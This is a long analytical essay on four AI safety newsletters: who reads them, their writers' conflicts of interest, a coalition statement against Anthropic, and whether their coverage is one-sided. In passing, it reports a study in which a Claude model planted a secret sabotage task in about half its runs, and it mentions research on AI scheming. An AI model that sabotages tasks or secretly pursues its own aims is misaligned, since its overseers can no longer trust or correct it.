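These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the newsletters. If Clark's 70,000 is the size of his mailing list, and his subscribers open emails at the rates Shah recorded, between 27,000 and 35,000 people open a typical issue. If it is his number of weekly readers, his list must be much longer, or many people must read him on the web. At the same rates, 9,000 to 11,500 people would open an issue of AISN. These estimates are only illustrations, since Shah wrote for specialists and a general newsletter's readers may behave differently.

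Email subscriber counts also miss some readers. Mowshowitz's posts appear on WordPress and LessWrong as well as Substack, and anyone may republish them with credit and a link. On the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he tells people to subscribe only if they find his posts worth reading and want the posts or reminders by email, so regular readers who don't want the emails may never subscribe.

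### How Shah studied his readers

The most detailed public account of a digest's readers is more than seven years old. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah wrote that he didn't know who most of his 889 subscribers were. He thought people working on AI safety, including strategy and policy, could make up only 100 to 200 of them. He wrote mainly for technical safety researchers and didn't explain their jargon, so he was surprised that the other 700 or so found the newsletter valuable.

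Shah picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk. Four belonged to the community concerned with such risks, and two more were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Three were students, three had a general interest in the subject, two worked with AI startups, and he couldn't trace the remaining five. The six researchers make up 24% of the sample, but because it was so small, their share of the whole list could have been anywhere from about 10% to 45%. Shah also found it very hard to tell why the people he didn't already know had subscribed.

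By the time of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, the list had nearly tripled to 2,443 addresses, but the number of people opening each issue had only about doubled, from about 450 to about 950. The share who clicked on a link had fallen from 10–15% to 4%, or from roughly 90 to 130 people in 2019 to about 100 in 2021. Shah wasn't too worried about the clicks, partly because his fuller summaries gave people less reason to open the originals. But an editor who looked only at the subscriber count would have overestimated how much the audience had grown.

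Early in the pandemic, the open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah had no idea why.

Shah heard comments on the newsletter's content only once every three or four weeks, apart from those of one colleague he talked to often. So he asked anyone who had read an issue in the previous two months to take a three-minute survey. This definition of a reader was sensible, but people who like a newsletter are more likely to answer questions about it. Shah also preferred respondents to read his own assessment first, which could have influenced their answers. Two years later he was still unsure how much good the newsletter did.

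### Transformer's growth targets

Transformer has published both targets and a subscriber count, so outsiders can compare them. Roush (2025) reposted one of its job adverts on 2 April 2025, in *Transformer seeks a managing editor*. In the full advert, Transformer asked the new editor to help with marketing, "with the aim of growing our subscriber base to 40,000 within a year".

On 9 April 2026 Hashim reported just over 11,000 subscribers, about 28% of the 40,000 target. The year may not have been over, since the managing editor's job was due to start in July 2025, but *Transformer* was very unlikely to gain another 29,000 subscribers in three months. Hashim set a new goal of more than 20,000 by the end of 2026, about half the original target, with a later deadline.

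In April, *Transformer* needed about 9,000 more subscribers in under nine months, or roughly 1,000 a month. It's hard to tell whether this was realistic, because Hashim wrote that the publication had grown to 11,000 since its relaunch in September 2025 but didn't say how many it started with. At the relaunch, *Transformer* mentioned only "thousands of you". If it had 5,000 subscribers then, it was adding about 850 a month and needed to speed up slightly. If it had 8,000, it was adding about 430 and needed to more than double its pace. The April count is still the most recent available.

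The first target, 40,000 subscribers, was very ambitious. AISN, which began a year before *Transformer* opened to the public, had just over 20,000 in May 2026. The target also had little to do with *Transformer*'s stated purpose of informing decision-makers. A newsletter could reach most of the people who write AI policy in Washington and London with far fewer subscribers, or have 40,000 and miss nearly all of those people.

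*Transformer* also advertises on LinkedIn, where advertisers can choose an audience by employer and job title. This may bring in the right people, but it makes a rising subscriber count harder to interpret, since people who sign up through an advert may care less than those who come through a colleague's recommendation. In 2019 Shah similarly thought that people who arrived through publicity were unlikely to have the background his newsletter assumed. In 2021 he guessed that publicity might raise the open rate for a while, because new subscribers are probably more likely to open their emails. Both guesses could be right, and an editor could check by comparing how many subscribers from each source still open the newsletter six months after joining.

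Hashim wanted to hire a head of audience who could run such experiments and turn the results into "concrete editorial and distribution decisions". The new hire would also work with reporters and editors on headlines and framing, so what *Transformer* learns about its readers could affect how it presents the news.

### Researchers

No independent survey appears to have measured how many AI safety researchers read any of the four digests. The closest is a survey from summer 2022, in which a podcaster asked people interested in AI alignment about courses, books, talks and newsletters. He had other people promote it so that knowing he ran it wouldn't affect how respondents rated his podcast. Ninety-nine people rated how useful they found the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

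Respondents who were paid to do technical alignment work gave Shah's newsletter an average rating of 3.2, second only to a research programme called AI Safety Camp. The podcaster also multiplied each average by the number of people who had used the resource. The newsletter's total among these professionals was at most 19, so no more than six of them can have rated it. The same arithmetic gives at least 46 users among all respondents, so the newsletter evidently reached many people who were interested in the field.

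We can't draw conclusions about the news digests from the survey, because *Import AI* wasn't on its list of resources and the other three didn't exist yet. Someone could repeat the survey today with all four included, but they would need to sample from staff lists at laboratories and research groups. An open invitation on a forum would mostly reach forum readers, who are more likely than others to read these newsletters.

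Readers' own accounts are more recent but far less systematic. In *How do you follow AI (safety) news?*, peterhartree (2024) asked EA Forum members how they kept up. He had noticed that people working in AI safety, including leaders, sometimes learned of important papers or facts months or years later than they would have liked. If he was right, professionals either weren't reading the digests or were missing things in them.

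One person replied that each of Mowshowitz's posts covered almost everything important they had seen up to that point. Another, signing as "Cillian_", called *Transformer*'s weekly briefing "great". This seems to be Cillian Crosson, the executive director of Tarbell, which now publishes *Transformer*. His praise is poor evidence of what independent readers think, though it may well be sincere.

peterhartree himself has a backlog of unread newsletters, including some he considers essential. A publisher would count him as a subscriber to every one of them, and he would probably recommend them to a friend.

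Recommendation lists have the same problem. *Who I Follow* states that its author reads everything by Mowshowitz, but most lists don't include that information. *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (Robertson and Elverlin, 2025) announced a page of recommended sources on AISafety.com, a directory for people who want to learn about the field. A commenter soon suggested four more newsletters and three podcasts. Another list, on the EA Forum, describes AISN as "our newsletter", so its compiler evidently copied the publisher's own description. A newsletter that appears on many lists has a good reputation among the people who make them, and newcomers probably find it more easily, but the lists don't show how many researchers read it.

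### Officials and their staff

*Transformer* makes the strongest claim about readers in government. In a spring 2025 job advert, it wrote that its subscribers included "senior officials in the US and UK governments" and leaders at every major AI company. It repeated this almost word for word late that year in *We're hiring a policy reporter*. Neither advert included numbers, and a publication trying to attract applicants has a reason to sound important.

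The claim is quite likely true, partly because two senior officials in each country would be enough to make it true, even if an assistant handled their email or they never opened an issue. In April 2026 Hashim added that *Transformer* had grown particularly in Washington, again without giving a number.

Without naming anyone, *Transformer* could publish how many subscribers with government email addresses opened at least one issue in the past month. The count would miss officials who subscribe from personal accounts and would include junior staff along with senior ones, but it would still be much more informative than a statement that some officials subscribe.

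Outsiders can already check *Transformer*'s list of citations, which includes *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *Politico*. A journalist who cites an article has probably read at least part of it. But these outlets may have cited *Transformer*'s original reporting, so the citations are better evidence that journalists read the publication than that they rely on its weekly digest.

Zvi Mowshowitz offers personal evidence in a post on writing. He says that his work has brought him various opportunities, and that some people in the Trump administration are very aware of opinion on Substack and Twitter. He also mentions Dean Ball, who went to work in the White House and, according to Mowshowitz, has strongly influenced policy. Ball's career is good evidence that a writer can gain influence in government, but he had that influence while working there, which is different from having officials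 read a newsletter.

No independent survey of congressional staff or civil servants appears to have covered the four digests. Until one does, an editor can reasonably assume that some officials read them, but not that a typical official does.

### Whether a few readers matter most

Mowshowitz thinks the size of a newsletter's subscriber list matters much less than who is on it. He was answering Noah Smith, an economics blogger with over 300,000 subscribers, who worried that bloggers were losing influence and that Substack rewards writers for maximising subscriptions. Mowshowitz replied that he has far fewer subscribers than Smith, largely because he doesn't try to maximise the number. He believes impact follows a power law, in which a few cases account for most of the total. On this view, most of a newsletter's effect comes from getting the right information to a few people who will act on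 it.

Mowshowitz also thinks, like the writer Alex Danco, that most people hear about a successful post secondhand. He imagines ideas passing through four levels. People at the first level come up with new ideas, and those at the second understand, combine and compare them. People at the third can follow those at the second and explain the ideas to the public, who make up the fourth. A technical newsletter could therefore influence millions of people through a few hundred readers at the second and third levels, and its length may even help by putting off everyone else.

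The argument is plausible for AI policy, where a few congressional offices draft the important bills and a few companies train the most powerful models. One staff member who learns from a newsletter that a draft bill has a flaw might change a law that affects millions of people.

But the argument is convenient for any writer with few subscribers, who can always suppose that they are the right people. When Mowshowitz agreed with a related claim, that writers should almost never set out to gain influence online, he admitted that he wanted it to be true and worried that he couldn't be objective. He also cares how many readers he has. He would like to write more about games but holds back because he has found that those posts drive some readers away permanently.

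Mowshowitz's experience with *The New York Times* fits the argument but doesn't prove it. He once published an article there, and says that nobody could pick out the date from a graph of his subscribers. He still thought the article was worth the considerable work, because the paper reaches important people he otherwise couldn't reach, and because he hoped it would lead to more articles. The lack of a visible jump means only that few *Times* readers signed up. The others may have learned something from the article without wanting several long emails a week, or they may have quickly forgotten it.

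He cites a chart by Lulu Cheng Meservey in which national outlets brought few new sales and Substack newsletters brought relatively many. But another newsletter writer replied to his post that a link in the *Times* had brought in about 50 times as many subscribers as a median day. Shah gained 112 subscribers, an increase of 27%, in a week when the policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted about his favourite newsletters. Brundage's followers were already interested in AI, so his recommendation probably reached many more people who were likely to subscribe than a general newspaper article would.

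An ordinary reader survey would be a poor test of Mowshowitz's argument because it could describe the typical subscriber very well and still miss the few who might account for most of a newsletter's influence. If there were 20 such readers among 11,000 subscribers, a random sample of 500 would include about one of them on average and would have roughly a 40% chance of including none.

A better approach would start from decisions and work backwards. A researcher could take 30 recent changes to AI bills or company safety policies, ask the people who drafted them where they first heard each idea, and then check the dates against the newsletters. Interviewees may forget or prefer to credit themselves, so drafts and emails from the time would help. The researcher would also need to include ideas that the newsletters promoted just as hard but that were never adopted. If officials and companies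 adopted the promoted ideas about as often as similar ones that the newsletters had ignored, there would be little reason to think that having a few important readers made much difference.

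## Handling the writer's own stake in the news

All four newsletters come from people with a stake in what they report. Clark co-founded one of the companies he covers, CAIS campaigns on the issues, *Transformer* depends on a funder with views about AI risk, and Mowshowitz sells advice. None of them hides this, but readers usually have to open another page to learn it.

### What each writer has at stake

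| Newsletter | Interest | Where readers can find it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Import AI* | Clark co-founded Anthropic and once directed policy at OpenAI | Substack About page | Whether he owns shares; what he leaves out because of his job |
| *AI Safety Newsletter* | CAIS campaigns on AI, and its executive director co-writes the issues | The byline and introduction of each issue | How far campaign plans decide which stories lead |
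| *Transformer* | Coefficient Giving provides most of its money; its editor has worked for effective altruist and safety groups | About page and 2024 launch post | Whether a group in the news has the same funder |
| *Don't Worry About the Vase* | Voluntary subscriptions, consulting and commissioned posts | About page | Who the clients and larger donors are |

On his About page, Clark calls Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI "an AI deployment company", so he favours his own side even in his disclosure. He doesn't mention shares, which founders usually own. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so anyone can now work out what a given stake is worth. Late that month, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, put the company's market value at close to $1 trillion. At that price, a 0.1% stake is worth about $1 billion.

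Clark doesn't repeat the disclosure beside items about Anthropic's models. He opened issue 480 with a quantum computing proof that a startup's software had found using a "non-public Anthropic model". In issue 482, he reported that Claude Opus 5 was the best model at speeding up software for Huawei's chips, and that Claude Fable 5.2 was one of only two that handled a faulty physics simulator reliably. Someone reading a forwarded copy would not know that Clark co-founded Anthropic.

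Still, outside researchers produced all these results, and Clark reports unflattering ones too. In the study he covered in issue 481, Claude Opus 5 was one of the two models most successful at sabotage, planting its secret task in about half of its runs.

Clark also has a stake in items that have little to do with Claude. Faster Huawei chips would help Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. Another item in issue 482 was about Noeri, a startup with $110 million that wants thousands of small, specialised models to replace the giant ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Noeri would compete with Anthropic too, though Clark described its plan without disparaging it.

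The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) doesn't present its newsletter as detached. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from earlier in 2026, advertised for an editor to help "shape how the world understands" the field. Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, is a named author of all twelve issues it published from June to November. The titles of those issues name Anthropic and OpenAI four times each, which doesn't suggest a fixation on Anthropic.

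Hashim edits *Transformer* and is on the leadership team of its parent organisation, Tarbell. When he opened *Transformer* to the public in 2024, he said that he used to advise many AI safety organisations on communications, and admitted that "the potential for bias is there". The current About page includes his old job at the Centre for Effective Altruism but not the advisory work or the admission.

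On that page, *Transformer* promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. The promise doesn't cover other groups that receive the funder's money. In 2024 Hashim wrote that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, funded a lot of work on AI safety and advocacy. *Transformer* could therefore keep its promise while reporting on an advocacy group without disclosing that they have the same main funder.

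Mowshowitz publishes his prices on the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase. He charges $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or half that rate for non-commercial projects he considers clearly worthwhile. Clients can also hire him to write a post at the same hourly rates. He refuses jobs that he thinks would do more harm than good, but he doesn't list his clients or say whether he would label a commissioned post.

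His paying subscribers get nothing extra, and he invites anyone who wants to give more to contact him. He also expects companies that train AI on his writing to pay him on the same terms as other authors, so he could in principle earn money from the companies he reviews. He has signed confidentiality agreements, but all of them let him disclose that they exist, so he is free to answer readers who ask whether he has one with a particular company.

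### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published a three-sentence statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They included Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

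CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, but was more open about this in its newsletter than in its press release or on the statement's website. In AISN #86, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the statement "was led by CAIS". In the press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said only that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing it. The website names no organiser, though both contact addresses belong to CAIS and Hendrycks is the last signatory listed.

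The newsletter's wording was less fair than its disclosure. Its headline, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", leaves out that the accuser was the newsletter's own publisher. Hiscott and Hendrycks then wrote that the statement "highlighted" Anthropic's risk-taking, and introduced its charges with "points out". Both verbs imply the charges are true. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web, used "accuses" and "alleges", and named CAIS as the organiser in the opening paragraph.

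Constantin also gave the details behind the charges. CAIS said that Anthropic had in February dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. CAIS had already covered the February change for AISN's subscribers in issue 69. The lobbying charge is harder to judge without hearing from Anthropic, because a company can oppose part of a bill for good reasons or selfish ones.

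In October, Mowshowitz criticised a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Three days later, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted a long reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, so readers of the blog could see some of the company's side of the lobbying argument.

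Cimino explained that policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill. He wrote that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped would become law. Mowshowitz answered that people understand a circulated bill as a request, and that he would now find the compromise unacceptable even on good terms.

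The headline was hardly neutral, but readers had Cimino's own words and could decide whether Mowshowitz had answered them. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the company "frustrating" and praised it for taking bold stands, some at substantial cost. He thought its safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate. He also wrote that the draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By November, a reader who relied on him would have had several specific reasons to distrust Anthropic and several to respect it.

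On 28 November, Nolan printed an Anthropic spokesperson's answer to safety critics in general. The spokesperson said the company wanted AI companies to compete on safety and that it remained "true to our vision". This didn't address the weakened pledges or the lobbying, but readers could at least see the company's answer alongside the views of former employees and of a safety researcher who had turned against it.

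Clark had the closest connection to the company, but as of 24 November his newest issue, number 482, mentioned neither the statement nor the share sale. He may have published it before the statement came out. He also had good reasons to stay quiet, because *Import AI* covers research more than business and lawyers generally advise company insiders to say little in public around a share offering. Still, a reader who used only *Import AI* would have missed a major dispute about Clark's own company.

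### The complaint about a Tarbell fellow

Besides publishing *Transformer*, Tarbell runs a fellowship that places early-career reporters in other newsrooms for several months. In autumn 2025, one of these fellows reported for NBC News that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself.

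OpenAI's representatives pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, helped fund Tarbell and also appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about this in December.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates funding from the fellows' work and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He found it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing the findings. Coefficient Giving, another of Tarbell's funders, said it was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and the owner of The Verge also said the fellows work under those newsrooms' own editors.

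Crosson was right that a reporter's source of pay doesn't make a story false, but OpenAI was also right that readers should have known about it, since a group in the story had helped to fund the programme that paid the reporter. NBC added the note, which suggests that its editors agreed. A firewall may protect a story from interference, but readers can't judge how well the firewall works if they don't know about the funding.

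Tani gave his own judgement in a separate section. He thought Tarbell fellows had produced interesting work and real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But with trust in the media at a record low, he suggested that editors "may want to think twice" before taking in journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. He also mentioned that Semafor had briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He put this in brackets beside his list of the newsrooms involved, where readers were most likely to want it.

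OpenAI's complaint was about the fellowship, not *Transformer*'s reporting. Tarbell's defence is also stronger for the fellowship than for *Transformer*, because at NBC, editors who don't work for Tarbell decide what to publish. *Transformer* says that it is editorially independent of Tarbell too, but Hashim helps to lead both, and no outside newsroom decides what *Transformer* publishes.

The November statement shows how complicated *Transformer*'s own disclosures could become. Three leaders of the Future of Life Institute, including its chair, Max Tegmark, signed it. Tani described Coefficient Giving, under its old name, as a foundation with ties to Anthropic. *Transformer* would therefore have connections to both sides of the dispute. Its promise to disclose covers "our funders", but it isn't clear whether that includes organisations that give to Tarbell without funding *Transformer* directly.

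### How far the usual defences go

Disclosure lets readers allow for a writer's interests, but it doesn't tell them how much to adjust, or even in which direction. A reader who knows about Clark's job might discount his good news about Claude and give his bad news extra weight, since he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Or Clark might be harder on Claude than he would otherwise be, to look fair.

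Disclosure is also little help when a newsletter leaves out a story. A note beside an item can warn readers about its wording, but readers see no such note for an omitted story.

**Editorial independence** means that funders don't assign stories, read drafts or change conclusions. This is valuable, and *Transformer* has published work that its allies probably disliked. In its 30 October briefing, Hashim and colleagues tested safety groups' claim that AI was a big issue in the midterm elections. They found that industry-backed groups were right on one important point, because fewer than 0.5% of poll respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. They concluded that the truth lay somewhere between the two sides.

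But a funder can shape coverage without touching an article, by choosing whom to fund. Coefficient Giving told Tani that its work reflects a belief that AI has enormous potential but could also pose unprecedented risks. A funder that believes this will naturally prefer a publication that takes transformative AI seriously over one that treats it as hype. Even if Hashim writes exactly what he thinks every week, the funder will have helped decide which views reach readers free of charge.

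An editor may also think about whether the grant will be renewed, even if the funder never mentions it. Hashim said in 2024 that Tarbell's support let him make everything on *Transformer* free. One critical article about a funder would be weak evidence that hopes of renewal don't affect coverage. A better test would be to compare several years of coverage with that of a publication that has different funders, choosing the events before reading either publication's articles.

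CAIS can't use this defence, because it is both the campaigner and the publisher. Mowshowitz can use it more easily than *Transformer*, since he has no main funder to please. But a client or large donor might still affect what he writes, and readers don't know who those people are.

Insider knowledge is the best reason to read a writer with a stake in the news. Clark can recognise an important result sooner than most reporters, and CAIS knew more about how the statement came together than any journalist. But insiders can't publish everything they know. Clark's item on the unreleased model in issue 480 contains only what the startup had published, though he may well have known more.

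Mowshowitz tries not to reveal secrets even through what he leaves out, so readers can't learn anything from his omissions. Confidential information makes a writer better informed but doesn't make the newsletter easier to check. Readers benefit most when the writer uses it to explain public evidence that they can look up.

### Checks an editor can apply

The easiest safeguard is to put the disclosure in the sentence that first names the organisation, so that it stays with the passage if someone forwards or quotes it. Clark would need only a few words, such as "Anthropic, which I co-founded". Hiscott and Hendrycks could have written, "CAIS, which publishes this newsletter, organised the statement, and one of this issue's authors signed it."

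Claude appears so often in *Import AI* that readers would soon ignore a disclosure at every mention. One line at the top of each issue would be enough, with a second disclosure where Anthropic is the main subject. An editor with funders should also check whether those funders give money to any group in a story, because readers are least likely to discover that connection.

A second editor should share as little of the writer's stake as possible. *Transformer*'s managing editor can catch an unfair sentence, but the same funder pays for his job. At CAIS, someone who had not worked on the statement could have read the item and asked whether "highlighted" should be "alleged". Writers who work alone could exchange drafts with a writer at another newsletter when a story concerns their employer or a client. They could also replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether they would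 still write the sentence.

An AI model can also have a connection to the story. Mowshowitz may see no sign of bias in Claude's suggestions for his posts, but for a post about Anthropic, it would be sensible to try another company's model too.

Before publishing an accusation, an editor should ask the accused to reply to each specific charge. A general question tends to get a general answer, like the one about Anthropic's vision. It would be better to ask why the company dropped its commitment to pause, or which parts of a named bill it had asked legislators to change. If the company has already replied in public, the editor can quote the relevant part and then answer it, as Mowshowitz did with Cimino. An organisation planning a public attack can ask for this reply in advance, since it knows the date before anyone else.

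A writer who can't cover a subject for legal or personal reasons could say so in a standing rule on the About page. Clark, for instance, could state that he doesn't report on Anthropic's shares or on public disputes about the company. Readers would then know to follow those stories elsewhere. When the newsletter's own publisher is the news, the editor can link to an outside report, such as Constantin's, near the top of the item so that readers can compare it with the publisher's account.

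## Testing whether the selection is one-sided

A digest can be accurate and disclose its interests but still give readers only one side of an argument. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways this can happen.

An epistemic bubble is a set of sources from which other relevant voices are missing. It can form without anyone intending it, because people follow friends and colleagues, who tend to agree with them, and so never meet the best arguments against their views. An echo chamber is a set of sources that teaches its members to distrust outside voices. Members may hear from outsiders every day, but they have already learned to attribute whatever outsiders say to ignorance or bad faith.

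Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble may change their mind when they hear an argument they had been missing. In an echo chamber, the same argument can strengthen people's beliefs, because insiders had warned them that outsiders would make it.

### A test for each

To test for a bubble, an editor can list the people who ought to appear in the newsletter and count how many are missing. The list has to come from an outside source. For a bill, it could be the witnesses at a hearing. For a research finding, it could be everyone the main newspapers quoted, plus anyone who published a reply.

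To test for an echo chamber, the editor checks how writers treat the dissenters who do appear. It is fair to quote enough of a dissenter's argument for a reader to follow it and then answer their reasons, but worrying to go straight to their intelligence or motives. Rudeness alone is weak evidence, since Mowshowitz is often rude to people who share his fears. Under Nguyen's definition, the writer must systematically treat people as untrustworthy because they are outsiders.

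A newsletter can pass one test and fail the other. It might quote opponents constantly but sneer at all of them, or speak of them politely but almost never quote them.

### What the critics allege

One detailed version of the complaint comes from inside AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, staff reporter Celia Ford described how researchers worried about existential risk had built their own system of training, funding and publishing outside the universities, which let them work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told her that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

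Ford thought the field's speed had come with a drawback. Its donors very often have ties to effective altruism, and Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Funders and researchers live and work close together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many researchers publish on LessWrong, and they need the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. In her view, the result is a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

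One of Ford's examples involves Hendrycks, a digest writer. A surge of young researchers had entered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by studying its internal parts. Hendrycks has called this interest "misguided" and attributed it to the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Ford also reported on a paper about scheming, the suspected habit of some AI models of secretly pursuing their own aims. The paper compared current research with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, when researchers read too much into what the animals did.

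Ford's readers disagreed in the comments on Transformer. One thought insularity had created an echo chamber whose members had never learned to explain themselves to outsiders, and complained that the field talks about extinction in 2100 instead of the teenager who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Another called most of the critique "a few years out of date" because training programmes now recruit widely, and doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. A third agreed that the researchers live in a bubble but thought this was necessary to get anything done.

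Ford was writing about researchers, and most of her evidence doesn't apply directly to newsletters, which can't, for example, hold back news for peer review. But her complaint still applies to them indirectly. If a small community produces most of the research on AI risk, an editor who summarises that research perfectly will repeat the community's mistakes, and the selection will be one-sided even though it represents the field fairly.

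Other critics allege a campaign. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that effective altruist donors have paid for a network of groups to spread fear of human extinction. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, instead accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Sacks means that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would shut out startups and open models.

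Sacks's charge is against Anthropic, and the newsletters' recent treatment of the company doesn't fit it well. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) led with the safety movement's dismay. Mowshowitz attacked the draft, and CAIS later organised a public statement against the company. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the exception. Sacks could still reply that strict rules would help Anthropic whatever the newsletters' writers think of it, so its critics might serve its interests without wanting to.

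Weiss-Blatt's charge applies more closely to the newsletters, because some of the same funding is involved. In that October briefing, *Transformer* announced that it was leaving Tarbell to become an independent organisation, and invited foundations to fund it. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, thanked people for trusting him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. He may therefore report on groups he has helped to fund. But "campaign" suggests coordination, and people with the same donors and friends can produce similar coverage without coordinating.

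The complaint that the newsletters neglect present harms is half right. The June issues covered such harms, but mostly by reporting how institutions responded.

### The writers' replies

The writers can defend their selection by pointing to the opponents they quote. In April 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, devoted a whole post to an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and delayed his weekly update by a day because of the argument it had started. He has also printed long replies from Anthropic and Hugging Face. His readers probably know that informed people disagree with him.

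*Transformer* publishes outside writers. In the last week of October it ran an article by Kevin Frazier on whether Anthropic's complicated ownership structure would protect its safety mission once it sold shares. James Ball has written for it about what might follow if the AI bubble bursts. These contributors bring other interests and expertise, but a writer could cover either subject without doubting that AI is dangerous.

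Both publications also criticise their own side, as in Ford's article. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that an essay by Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist writers, "seems deeply confused", and called their dispute the big debate of the week. In *AI #185* (September 2026), Mowshowitz praised an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for warning that alignment was falling behind, but complained that it made the evidence sound less alarming than it was.

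This defence is weaker than it looks, because insiders can argue with each other while outsiders are still missing. Mowshowitz wanted Pachocki to be more worried. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim told "safetyists" to "show some backbone and keep fighting". He was replying to the writers Leicht and Ball, who favoured a deal for a federal law that would override state AI laws. He agreed that it was worth trying to get something into law, but proposed a narrower bargain that would override state laws only on the most powerful models. His reply is reasoned and addresses real opponents, but he wrote it as an adviser to one camp.

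The newsletters do not all give the same impression, however. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, covered the bill but described a Congress focused on other things, with the Senate in recess until the 14th. Within a week, Mowshowitz wrote that it no longer seemed so crazy to think such a ban might pass, so someone who read both would have had good reason to be unsure about its chances.

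Finally, many subscribers surely read other things too, but this may not make up for a one-sided digest if those sources present similar views. A person who reads all four digests, LessWrong and the EA Forum could still miss the economists, security specialists and lawyers who think the whole group is mistaken.

### Audience capture

Audience capture happens when a writer drifts towards whatever existing readers reward. It could make a newsletter one-sided even if its writer started out fair and had no funder, because readers who dislike a post leave and the rest ask for more of what they liked.

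Mowshowitz feels this pressure when he holds back posts about games. He thinks his main protection is that he doesn't try to maximise subscribers. That frees him from the tastes of a mass audience, but it could make him more vulnerable to pressure from the few readers he most wants to reach, since an editor who writes for people in AI policy has a strong reason to keep their respect.

The clearest evidence in his favour is that he keeps writing about alignment and policy, his least viewed subjects. Likes vary more than views. His two most liked posts from April 2026 were about Claude Mythos, with 149 and 132 likes, followed by the post on Huang with 112. The next day's weekly update had 62. Readers seem to have rewarded big news and a big argument, but the likes don't show whether they wanted to be alarmed.

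In November he told his readers that he could tell they were listening and "taking what I say to heart". An editor who hears this from readers every week may find it hard to disappoint them. One check would be to list the writer's failed predictions and see whether they lean towards what readers hoped or feared. Hashim's 2025 mistake about the moratorium, which Transformer corrected that Friday, is poor evidence of flattery because he was attacking his own movement for losing.

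### A small source audit

The table below applies the first test to three complete texts. *Transformer*'s lead article of 30 October 2026, by Hashim, is about whether AI was a big issue in the midterm elections. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) came out the day before and has 38 entries in its contents list. The comparison is Friedland's *policy.ai*, a monthly newsletter from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Each issue has a one-line subtitle naming its main stories, and the table uses the ten subtitles from 2025.

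The count for the article includes each named source once. The counts for the other two include each entry or subtitle that names at least one member of the group, so a line can count in more than one row. A company counts only if it develops AI and its own name appears.

| Group | *Transformer*'s lead article (6 sources) | *AI #192* contents list (38 entries) | *policy.ai* subtitles (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
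| Companies | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Safety groups and their allies | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Press, including its polls | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Academics | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Government and political parties | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Sceptics of AI risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the two digests and the security policy newsletter from Georgetown's CSET (last column) all score zero because none names a sceptic in its subtitles. This is probably because short summaries describe events and leave critics for the text. CSET is not a perfect control, since it began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, but anyone who treats the digests' zeros as proof of bias would have to say the same about CSET's.

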